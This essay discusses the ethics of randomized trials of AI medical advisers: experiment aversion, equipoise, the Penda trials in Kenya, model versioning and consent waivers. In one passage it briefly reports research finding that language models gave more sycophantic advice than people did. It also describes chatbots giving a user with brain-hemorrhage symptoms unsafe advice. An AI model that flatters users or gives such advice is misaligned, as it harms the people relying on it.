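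These figures leave out any harm from waiting. Suppose that a million people need advice every year, that the trial takes a year, and that there is a 90% chance the AI helps. Immediate release would then prevent 7,500 errors a year on average, and waiting a year loses nearly all of that benefit. In each later year, the trial prevents an average of 1,500 errors, because it removes a 10% chance of releasing an AI that causes 15,000 a year. The trial therefore takes about five years to make up for the delay. Researchers could avoid most of the delay by releasing the AI to everyone except a random 20,000 people, but then 980,000 would be exposed to it before anyone knew whether it was harmful.

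### What the sum leaves out

Trials can give the wrong answer. Let e be the probability that this happens, and assume for simplicity that it is the same whether the AI helps or harms. The expected number of errors prevented then falls to 5,760 × (1 − 2e). That is 4,608 if the trial is wrong 10% of the time, 2,880 if it is wrong 25% of the time, and zero if it is wrong half the time.

With 20,000 people in each arm, bad luck would very rarely make a helpful adviser look harmful. A flawed design is more likely to mislead. The researchers might choose unusually well-run clinics, stop before slow harms appear, or count only the errors that are easy to detect. The vendor might replace the model after the trial, leaving the public with a version nobody tested. The calculation also depends on the company acting on the results. If it would release the adviser whatever the researchers found, the trial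 would prevent no errors.

The sum also leaves out who bears the risk. If the AI turns out to be harmful, 300 people in the trial make errors they would otherwise have avoided, and the results protect everyone else. They need advice only once, so they can't benefit from the results and don't meet Meyer's condition. Patients who return to the same clinic could meet it.

The problem gets worse if the AI is more likely to harm than to help. With only a 40% chance that it helps, the 20,000 people who get it can expect about 100 more errors in total, but later users can expect 3,840 fewer, so the total still strongly favors the trial. Adding up errors would therefore justify giving people something that will probably make them worse off, for the benefit of others. Fried's rule forbids this, though Veatch might allow it if the volunteers knew the odds.

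An average can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose the AI cuts the error rate to 8.5% for nine people in ten but raises it to 13.5% for the rest, perhaps because it handles their language badly. The overall rate is 9%, so the trial would count as a success. In the handbook, Meyer makes a related criticism of ethics committees, which have to give each study a single balance of risks and benefits even though the balance may vary widely between subjects.

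Consent isn't an input to the calculation, so the answer is 5,760 whether the 40,000 people volunteered or never knew about the trial. Meyer would reply that nobody asks for people's consent before an untested rollout either. That is true, but it leaves open whether somebody should ask.

### Whether people really object to experiments

Meyer first inferred the A/B illusion from public controversies, which show only the views of people angry enough to complain. Meyer and colleagues then looked for it in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Participants gave an average rating of 3.93 to printing the precautions on doctors' badges, 4.35 to displaying them on posters,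 and 2.74 to an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other.

The researchers found smaller gaps in six of seven scenarios outside ordinary medical care, including genetic testing, retirement plans and the design of autonomous vehicles, but not in the scenario about basic income. They also tested health care providers at Geisinger, a large American health system, who disliked the experiments about as much as the public did. In an earlier survey of 126 people there, most of them clinicians, 98% agreed that a learning health system was necessary for good care.

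The reasons people gave are better evidence of an illusion than their ratings. None of the descriptions mentioned consent, but in the four experiments where the researchers classified the comments, 18% of participants who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with less than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone.

Some participants may have had better reasons. About one in ten thought that experts already knew the right answer or ought to. Someone who believes this can sensibly trust a director who decides to use posters, since the decision suggests that the director knows they work, and distrust one who runs an experiment. Other participants may have disliked leaving treatment to chance, since half the people in an experiment might get the worse option. To test this, the researchers described a walk-in clinic where some doctors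 prescribe drug A, others prescribe drug B, and patients see whoever is free. Chance already decides which drug each patient gets, but people still rated a randomized comparison lower. The gap was 0.64 standard deviations in one sample but only 0.15 in another, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued that most of these results have a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of diners can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert is unacceptable to 30% of them, and so is a peanut dessert, but an experiment that serves one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even though nobody objects to experiments as such. A proper test for aversion to experiments would compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the option they like least.

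Each participant had rated only one decision, so the three critics used new data to help estimate the missing ratings. Across the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the experiment had an average rating of 3.48 and the less-liked option 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They left out the hospital and drug scenarios but thought the wording of both was unfair. In the hospital scenario, for instance, only the people who read about the experiment learned that the director had two ways to save lives and was withholding one from each patient.

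The same three researchers had reached a similar conclusion in *Critical Condition*, which reports six studies of corporate experiments. When participants accepted every policy in an experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent.

Consent can be valuable even when a random test is no more dangerous than a rollout, because people often know things about themselves that the experimenter doesn't. Neither side was discussing this, but the dessert example shows it. Serving everyone dairy makes 30% of the diners ill. Serving the desserts at random makes 15% ill from dairy and 15% ill from peanuts, so the same number fall ill, although twice as many are at risk. Asking the diners first would have prevented all of the illness.

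Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then used the stricter test, having 1,955 people each rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower, on average, than their own least favorite policy. So some people do object to experiments as such. But while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

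It is less clear how far this result generalizes. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven online studies of medical scenarios by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis. They recruited people in several Western countries, changed the wording and offered more ways to respond. They found the aversion only in the one study that copied the original exactly, and concluded in 2023 that there is no general aversion to experiments. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the team had changed too many things at once to know which mattered. Participants had to judge several hospitals on six measures each, and may have stopped paying attention. The aversion also appeared on some measures.

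The largest of the later studies is *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians, mostly nurses, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the trial below their least favorite option, while 6% to 35% rated it above their favorite. Both groups were much more positive about a trial of COVID vaccines, which 65% of the public and 58% of the clinicians ranked as the best choice. In separate work, the researchers had found that people object less if they read that participants will consent, but some still object.

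None of the scenarios in the three American studies involved AI advice. The closest was the design of autonomous vehicles, which was the only scenario where Heck and colleagues didn't find aversion on the stricter test. There, 42% ranked the experiment best and 31% ranked it worst. People may accept trials more readily when they believe nobody knows the answer yet, which would also explain the vaccine result. If so, they might welcome a trial of a new AI adviser, unless they assume the company already knows whether it works. This is a guess that should be tested.

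The surveys can't settle whether a trial is ethical, but people's objections affect what institutions are willing to do. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (2025) reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to roll out a program on a large scale, even though its effects were uncertain, than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it. Politicians wanted to show that they were acting and worried that the public wouldn't accept randomization.

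### Whether a worse alternative excuses a trial

In the newspaper article, as quoted in Meyer's later post, Meyer's argument applies only "as long as we permit those in power to make unilateral choices." If a clinic may give every patient an untested AI adviser without asking, it is hard to see why it may not give one to half of them and compare the results. But the critics who call a release an experiment on the public deny that the clinic may give it to any patient without asking. In their view, a trial without consent wrongs the half who get the adviser, and doing less harm than a full rollout does not justify it.

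A lesser wrong can be the best option if a greater one will otherwise happen, so the case for a trial depends largely on who controls the alternative. Suppose the clinic network's board has already voted to switch on the adviser in all 20 clinics on Monday, and a researcher persuades it to start with ten chosen at random. Patients in those ten clinics get the care they would have got anyway, and patients in the other ten get the adviser later. The researcher has made nobody's care riskier, and can defend the trial without agreeing with the board's decision.

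Now suppose the director hasn't decided anything and could turn the vendor down. Patients who get the adviser in a trial then face its risks because of the trial. The director can't excuse this by pointing to a rollout that nobody was going to force on the network. The director also can't excuse it by threatening to put the adviser in every clinic unless the ethics committee approves a trial without consent. The director controls both options, and people can't make their own conduct acceptable by threatening to do something worse. A university team that receives this ultimatum is in a harder position, because its refusal might leave patients worse off, so it could be justified in running the trial even though the director was wrong to demand it.

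One objection to a trial, even if both options are acceptable and the rollout is certain, is that random assignment treats equals unequally. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* cites trials in Kenya and South Africa where some people in the control groups thought it unfair that others had received money and they had not. Their complaint was reasonable, since everyone knows it is better to get money than not to. The objection is weaker for an AI adviser that may do harm, because nobody knows which group is better off until the results arrive.

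Another objection is that a trial can weaken accountability. A bad policy that affects everyone gives everyone, including people with influence, a reason to protest, whereas people in a secret test may not know that others are getting something different. This seems right, and it is a good reason for the review and disclosure that Meyer recommends. But it isn't a reason to prefer the rollout, since patients may not know about a rollout either.

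Meyer accepts that there is sometimes a third choice besides testing a practice on the public and imposing it untested. Some practices are wrong whatever their effects. If Facebook tried to swing an election by adjusting what users see, it should stop rather than measure how well the method worked. Other practices are risky enough that companies should test them on small groups before release, as they do with new drugs. Meyer mentions thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

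Meyer accepts that testing before release has limits, since somebody still has to try the product first. Carefully chosen volunteers may differ from ordinary users, and a short trial can miss slow or subtle harms, so a company may also need to run experiments after release. Nor can society wait for a trial of every change that people in power want to make. But digital products are unusually quick and cheap to test, which in Meyer's view gives their makers more responsibility to find out the effects in advance.

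If the AI could be withheld, the right comparison in the million-person example is between the first and last rows of the table. The trial still leads to 5,760 fewer expected errors, but it carries a 40% chance of 300 extra errors among the people who take part. This still supports running a trial, but it weakens much of the case for running it without consent, which depended on people getting the AI without being asked, whatever the researchers did. If they would otherwise have had usual care, the researchers are adding a risk and have to justify it as they would in any other study.

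Institutions can still hold back some AI products but not others. General chatbots are already public, and an ethics committee can't stop someone from asking one about a rash. But a clinic that buys an AI adviser for its record system, or a school that buys an AI tutor, could choose to wait. If the adviser in the example does help, however, refusing it forever would mean 10,000 avoidable errors for every million people. The director therefore has a much better case for keeping it out of the clinics while volunteers test it than for never testing it.

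## Whether experts are uncertain about AI advice, and for how long

Asking volunteers to test the clinics' AI adviser makes sense only if nobody yet knows whether it helps patients. What experts must be unsure about is fairly clear with a new drug, because the drug acts directly on the person who takes it. Genin and Grote (2021) point out in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that advice is different. An AI system that reads scans or checks notes gives a second opinion to the clinician, who still chooses and provides the treatment. The clinician may ignore that opinion, or it may make no difference to the treatment.

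Experts can agree that a system is accurate and still disagree about whether patients do better with it, and only the disagreement about patient outcomes counts as clinical equipoise.

An AI can be accurate and still benefit few patients. Suppose that clinicians on their own would make 100 errors in 1,000 visits. The AI spots 80 of them, and the clinicians act on 40 of its warnings. Most of those 40 patients would have recovered anyway, so only 5 end up better off. False alarms also lead to unnecessary treatment that harms 2 other patients, which leaves a net gain of 3. Now suppose that a better model spots 95 of the errors, with as many false alarms as before, and that clinicians act on the same share of its warnings. That looks like a big improvement in a test, but it helps only about one more patient per 1,000 visits.

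### Which experts have to disagree

Different experts know about different parts of that example. AI researchers know how often a model spots errors in test cases. Clinicians know how they respond to a pop-up warning when ten people are waiting. Epidemiologists can estimate how many patients would have recovered anyway. An AI researcher who is 95% sure that the model is accurate may have no informed opinion about how it affects patients.

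An ethics committee should therefore look for disagreement among people who have thought about the whole sequence, such as researchers who have studied similar tools in use and clinicians who have tried them. Developers are a difficult case because they usually know more about their model than anyone else but also gain from a favorable verdict. By Freedman's reasoning, their confidence counts only as far as their evidence would persuade competent outsiders, so a company that keeps its results private can't cite them to show that the disagreement is over. The company also shouldn't support a trial if those results already show that one arm is worse, because outsiders would then disagree only because they hadn't seen the results.

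Experts who disagree about a system may still agree on how to test it. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* describes a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds. The study concerned AI that acts on its own, not AI that gives advice. The panelists disagreed about how much such AI differs from conventional medical interventions, but agreed that researchers should choose the outcomes in advance and measure performance in different populations and settings. Such agreement matters for Freedman's second condition, that a successful trial can reasonably be expected to end the dispute.

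### Why good test scores don't end the disagreement

Bad test scores can make a trial unnecessary, since an adviser that misses most emergencies in testing is unlikely to catch them in a clinic. Good scores are much less informative. Genin and Grote note that many early studies compared AI with doctors at diagnosing the same images, although in a clinic the doctor would also have the patient's history and could order other tests. One system for diagnosing childhood cataracts did well in a study of this kind, but in a later randomized trial it was less accurate than senior consultants.

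AI that is accurate in the clinic may still not help patients. In trials of AI that looks for growths during a colonoscopy, doctors found more small polyps, but it is debatable whether finding them prevents cancer. Genin and Grote worry that patients then have unnecessary biopsies and treatment. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* cites a trial of software that interpreted babies' heart traces during labor. The trial found no better outcomes for mothers or babies.

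The effect also depends on who gets the advice. Genin and Grote describe a study in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with an AI system's help. Less experienced doctors improved significantly, but experienced doctors improved only slightly. When experienced doctors had been confident in a diagnosis and changed it to agree with the AI, the change tended to be a mistake. Testing the AI alone couldn't have revealed these effects.

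The gap can be even larger when the public uses AI without a professional. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

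When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the control group. They chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

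Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real people would have predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions when their users scored below 20% on the scenarios. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, and their results did not predict well which scenarios people would find hard.

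The scenarios were invented, so nobody was frightened or in pain. The researchers also collected the data in 2024, with models that are now well behind the best ones, and a newer model might ask better questions and explain itself more clearly. The study therefore can't show that today's chatbots fail their users, but it does show that an excellent exam score is poor evidence that a chatbot will serve its users well.

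### Trials that measure time, ratings and behavior

Some trials find clear benefits because they measure something that is easier to change than health. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot at two hospitals in western China. It interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The trial included 111 specialists and randomly assigned 2,069 patients or their caregivers to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it.

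Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes after patients used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. Patients rated communication 3.99 out of 5 with the chatbot and 3.44 without it. The specialists rated the chatbot group's reports 3.69 for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the control group's. But the control group's reports gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been more useful.

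These results could convince a hospital manager that the chatbot saves time, but they don't show whether patients get healthier. A shorter appointment could mean that the specialist was more efficient or that they missed something. Tao and colleagues found that the specialists' notes looked much the same with and without the chatbot, which suggests that it didn't greatly change their decisions. After a trial like this, experts can agree that the chatbot saves time and still disagree about its effect on health.

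Researchers can at least study whether people act on personal advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of language models that adapt to their users, cites 2025 work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it. In another study it cites, people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly, so they don't follow advice blindly. But people can follow advice without benefiting from it. The same paper cites research in which language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, flattering or agreeing with the person asking more often. A high rate of following such advice could be harmful.

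### The two studies at Penda

The Kenyan clinics provide the best evidence of how far an accurate adviser can improve health, because researchers there measured both errors and patient outcomes. Penda had begun using software to help clinicians before the trial, adding simple automatic reminders for some common conditions in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, while other improvements were under way, its clinicians' adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. In February 2024 Penda introduced a language model that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with the version that runs in the background and shows green, yellow or red.

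*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, but independent physicians rated the visits. Clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician with the AI who answered a survey thought it had improved their care.

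This would nearly have ended the disagreement if errors were all that mattered. But the physicians judged written notes, and the AI's tasks included finding gaps in those notes, so some of the improvement may have come from clinicians writing down what they would have done anyway. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

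The randomized trial studied patients more directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the AI (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025. Both the clinical officers and the patients gave written consent.

Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two family physicians, who didn't know which arm the patient was in, judged each reported case.

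Treatment failed slightly more often with the AI (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds ratio is the odds of failure with the AI divided by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 favors the AI. The 23% reduction that NPR reported is this adjusted figure.

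### Why adjusting the figures reversed the result

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it probably arose because the two arms' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The researchers randomized clinicians rather than patients, and some clinics had far more patients in one arm than the other. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the AI and 24 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where most patients got the AI, the raw total would make the AI look worse than it was.

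An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic but appears to increase them overall, because three-quarters of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for the clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients with others at the same clinic. Adjusting for the clinician also matters because one busy clinician with several failures can shift the raw total.

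The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, and it favored the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the raw totals differ by only eight failures, and a result that changes direction with the method of analysis doesn't justify much confidence.

### What the interval rules out

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. With 20 failures per 1,000 patients in the control arm, the confidence interval corresponds to between about 11 and 22 per 1,000 with the AI, which narrowly excludes a halving. Another of their estimates ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, which allows for a slightly larger benefit. Under either estimate, the AI probably didn't make failures much more common, and it may have had no effect.

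The trial provides much weaker evidence about rare harms. There were 14 hospitalizations or deaths among patients with the AI and 17 among the others. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI could have nearly doubled the odds of hospitalization or death without the trial detecting it.

An expert who thought there was a 5% chance that the AI reduces the odds of failure by 23%, and otherwise expected no effect, should raise that chance to about 14% after seeing the main result. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is −0.26 and the interval implies a standard error of about 0.17, so the estimate is 1.5 standard errors from no effect. Under the usual normal approximation, the result is e^(1.5²/2), or about 3, times as likely if the AI reduces the odds by 23% as if it does nothing.

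The evidence against harm is much stronger. The result is about 100 times as likely if the AI has that benefit as if it does equally large harm by raising the odds of failure by 30%. The trial should therefore have largely reassured experts who feared that the AI would make treatment failure much more common, but those who thought it would make no difference can reasonably still think so.

Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. One reason for this result is that many people who visit a primary care clinic get better with little treatment. Another may be how clinicians responded to the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings, the most serious kind, and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so. Clinicians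 followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

### Testing a model that is soon out of date

By the time Korom and colleagues published their study in 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all more capable than the GPT-4o model that Penda used. The trial's results came out more than a year after the first patient enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues accept that newer versions will probably reason better and call their results a "temporal benchmark." A skeptic could reply that, by then, people no longer needed an answer to the question the trial had tested.

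The researchers enrolled everyone in about 12 weeks, but the journal didn't accept the paper until ten and a half months later. Posting the results as soon as they were ready would therefore have done more to keep them relevant than running a smaller trial.

A more capable model isn't always a better adviser. Korom and colleagues explain that Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast. Models that reason for longer could handle difficult cases better, but clinicians needed a warning before they had told the patient what would happen next. Penda also spent a lot of effort adjusting when the AI gave a red warning. In early tests, it gave so many about missing details of a patient's history that Penda had to relax the standard. A new model with the same instructions might find more problems and give so many warnings that clinicians ignore them.

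For these reasons, there is a good case for freezing the model, which means using one version throughout the trial, so that everyone knows what the researchers tested. If they update the model halfway through, they measure an average of two versions. Suppose the old version prevents 6 failures per 1,000 patients and the new one causes 2. With half the patients on each, the trial would show that the AI prevents 2 failures per 1,000, and clinics would install the new version, which is harmful.

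Even when researchers plan to keep the same model version throughout a trial, it can be unclear which version they used. Agweyu and colleagues list their model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they started enrolling patients in April. Either the label is slightly wrong or the model changed in the first few weeks.

Freezing the AI version during a trial raises an ethical problem if a better one comes out, because people in the AI arm keep getting the old one. If the new version only scores higher on tests, experts don't yet know that it is better for patients, for the same reasons they didn't know whether the old one was, so keeping the old one wrongs nobody. But if the researchers find that the old version gives dangerous drug doses for small children, no competent expert would want to keep using it unchanged, and the researchers should correct it or stop using it for children, even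 if that spoils the comparison.

Researchers can decide much of this before they start. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, a comment on the Delphi study, recommends that trial plans set thresholds in advance and state what will happen if a system crosses them. For example, if the AI performs worse for one group of patients, the researchers might have to modify it, restrict its use, monitor it more closely or not deploy it. The same rule would suit trials of AI advice, and would also stop a vendor from quietly introducing a new version because interim results looked disappointing.

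Another option is to add the new version as an extra arm. Researchers would randomly assign new patients to the old version, the new version or no AI, and compare only people who enrolled during the same period. Cancer researchers already run "immortal" trials, which can continue indefinitely as treatments are added and dropped. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* argues that equipoise is less useful as a guide to such designs and that other ethical tools become more important. In an AI trial, someone would have to check at each update whether experts still disagreed about every arm. Extra arms also require more patients, and the Penda trial was already too small.

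Genin and Grote leave open how to test a system that keeps learning after its developers release it. They warn that it could treat different groups of patients fairly during the trial and develop a new bias afterward. No single trial can rule that out, so such a system would need continued monitoring.

A trial of an old model can still be informative about a new one. Most of the warnings at Penda were right, so their quality doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. A more accurate model won't help much if clinicians still follow only part of its advice and most patients recover anyway. The trial's findings about clinicians and patients may therefore stay useful longer than its findings about GPT-4o, unless newer models are also much more persuasive.

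### Too early, then too late

Developers can always object that a trial is premature because the next version will be better. But once people rely on the system, developers may object just as strongly to taking it away from half of them. This is a version of Collingridge's control dilemma, and it means there may never seem to be a right time for a trial.

Clinicians also need time to get used to a new tool. Genin and Grote note that clinicians may concentrate harder at first because they feel they are competing with the machine, and that they don't yet know its weaknesses. Later they may learn to ignore it or depend on it too much. The early problems are worse in a short trial, so Genin and Grote recommend that trials run for more than a few weeks. At Penda, the AI's effect on errors grew after managers began encouraging clinicians to use it. During the earlier study, the share of the AI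 group's visits that would first have produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because clinicians had learned what triggered the warnings.

A longer trial is more likely to outlast its model, and a large enough one may take years. The trial at Penda's clinics enrolled about 113 patients a day. At that rate, it would take almost three and a half years to enroll the 139,000 people that Mateen thought necessary. But Penda handles over 1,000 visits a day. If 60% of patients were eligible, as in the trial, and all of them took part, enrollment would take less than eight months. Enrollment is limited mostly by how many patients the researchers can screen, enroll and phone, not by how many the clinics see.

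The researchers decided not to extend the trial because of the cost and difficulty. Mateen told NPR that he was working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Expanding its use may well be the right decision, but it will make a larger trial harder to run, because a health system that adopts the tool for everyone can no longer compare patients with and without it.

London and his colleagues recommend running a trial early, while only a minority of experts favors the new option. For an AI adviser, that is probably soon after it passes its tests and a small safety audit, and after the developers fix the faults that make clinicians switch it off. Penda came close to this timing, beginning its trial about three months after introducing the new version, when half its clinicians could still work without it.

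### When a control arm without AI becomes unacceptable

*Evidence-based uncertainty*, an article about equipoise, considers it ethically problematic to assign patients by chance once the superiority of one option "could be reasonably defended as established." The Penda trial doesn't come close to establishing that patients do better with the AI, so control patients in a similar trial at a hospital elsewhere would not miss a proven benefit.

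Researchers can sometimes show a benefit without counting deaths. Doctors already know that it is dangerous to give penicillin to someone with a severe penicillin allergy, so it would be enough to show that an AI adviser reliably stopped clinicians from doing this and rarely raised false alarms. Genin and Grote's objection to measuring accuracy doesn't apply here, because there is no doubt that avoiding the error protects the patient. A trial could leave the allergy warnings switched on in both arms and randomize only the AI's more speculative suggestions about diagnosis.

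Another test is what competent clinicians do outside trials. *Rejoinder*, a reply in a debate about trial design, argues that a trial may assign people to a treatment that only 40% of experts would give them in ordinary practice. By that reasoning, a control arm without AI is acceptable as long as a reasonable minority of good clinicians choose to work without it. But many clinicians work without an AI adviser because their employer hasn't bought one, not because they considered the evidence and decided against it, so their practice is weak evidence of what experts would recommend.

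A more revealing question is whether informed clinicians would turn the adviser on if it were free. Penda's cost only 4 cents per patient to run, excluding setup and maintenance, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with it. Many clinicians might use something so cheap even if they thought it probably did nothing for patients. Hellman argued that people can be uncertain about what works without being uncertain about what to do. If practically every informed clinician would turn the AI on, then a control arm without it would no longer be acceptable under Evans and London's version of equipoise, even if nobody had proved that the AI helped.

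Experts probably still disagree about whether clinicians should use AI for general diagnostic advice. The Penda trial couldn't detect rare harms, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills. A careful clinician could decline to use the AI for either reason. But experts could agree on what to do well before they agree on the size of the benefit, and possibly before anyone has finished a trial large enough to measure it.

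It also matters whether the trial withholds something new or takes away something people already have. If the network's 20 clinics have never used an AI adviser, the control patients get the care they would have had anyway. If all the clinicians have used one for two years, the researchers would have to switch it off for half of them. They might have good reason to, for instance if they suspected that clinicians had stopped thinking for themselves, but they would need evidence, since the clinicians may have lost some of their earlier skills.

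In trials of AI advice to the public, researchers often can't create a control group that uses no AI. Participants in the control group of Bean and colleagues' study still relied mostly on internet search or their own knowledge. As more people ask chatbots for this kind of advice, usual care will include chatbots, and trials will compare a new AI adviser with the AI that people already use.

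## Whose consent a trial of AI advice needs

In a drug trial, researchers need consent from the person who takes the drug. When AI advises a clinician, the advice goes to the clinician but may help or harm the patient, so it is less clear whom to ask. Agweyu and colleagues asked both clinicians and patients at Penda for consent, but other researchers testing software that advises clinicians have asked neither.

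### The clinician, the patient or both

*Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed guidance, which was written for trials that randomize groups such as clinics. It counts people as research participants if and only if they are the intended recipients of one of the options in the trial, or researchers deliberately alter their surroundings, interact with them to collect data about them, or obtain identifiable private information about them.

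In the network of 20 clinics, the clinicians are clearly participants because the adviser appears on their screens. The patients are harder to classify because they never see the advice. On a strict reading, they are neither its recipients nor people whose surroundings the researchers have altered. They become participants if the researchers phone them two weeks later or read their records. But if the clinics send the researchers only anonymous totals, the patients aren't participants, and only the clinicians have to consent.

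That result is reasonable for Weijer and colleagues' example, in which researchers teach hospital staff a new way to wash their hands and then collect data about patients. It seems wrong for an AI adviser that reads one patient's notes and comments on the diagnosis, because a bad suggestion can hurt the patient even if the researchers never learn who the patient is. Describing the intervention as AI-assisted care instead of advice would avoid the problem, because the patient would then be its intended recipient. The guidance doesn't settle which description is right. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, an analysis of 53 articles, found 24 gaps in the guidance, including three about identifying participants and four about consent.

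It is safer to treat both the clinician and the patient as participants, and then consider whether there is a good enough reason not to ask one of them for consent. In a trial, chance decides whether the doctor gets the AI's second opinion, and nobody yet knows whether it helps. A patient could reasonably care about both facts, even if agreeing to see a doctor means accepting the doctor's usual methods, such as consulting textbooks and colleagues without asking the patient.

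*Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* notes that when a trial evaluates training for health care providers, the providers themselves are often the participants, though researchers rarely identify them as such. An employer can normally require its staff to use new software, but that doesn't mean it can require them to be research subjects, whose mistakes the researchers will count and whose managers may want to see the results. Weijer and colleagues want professionals to give consent unless the conditions for a waiver are met, and ask ethics committees to look closely at recruitment when someone's place in a hierarchy makes it hard to refuse. In the network, the university team could ask the clinicians for consent itself and never tell the director who refused or how any individual performed.

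*When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* also raises the question of whether health professionals have a moral obligation to take part in trials meant to improve their own practice. They may, but that obligation would not give researchers the right to enroll them without consent, just as a duty to give to charity does not give anyone else the right to take the money from a person's account.

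### When a committee can waive consent

Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list the conditions for a waiver of consent in the 2009 text of the Common Rule:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
3. The researchers could not practicably do the research without it.
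4. Where appropriate, the subjects get more information afterward.

The current version keeps these conditions and adds that researchers who use identifiable information must show they couldn't practicably do without it. Weijer and colleagues ask only that the research not be feasible without the waiver and that the risk be minimal.

Under the rule, a risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Committees often accept that software advice poses only minimal risk. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* quotes from a trial of an alert in electronic health records that went ahead without the consent of patients or providers, on the grounds that the alert supplemented usual care, nobody had to respond to it, and it was unlikely to do harm. *Aggregating Patient Safety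 and Status Information in the Electronic Health Record* describes a planned trial of decision support in intensive care. The researchers intend to request a waiver of consent for patients and clinicians on similar grounds.

The network's director could give the same reasons for the AI adviser. But the trial is meant partly to find out whether the adviser does harm, and none of the reasons given for the alert shows that asking people for consent would have been impracticable.

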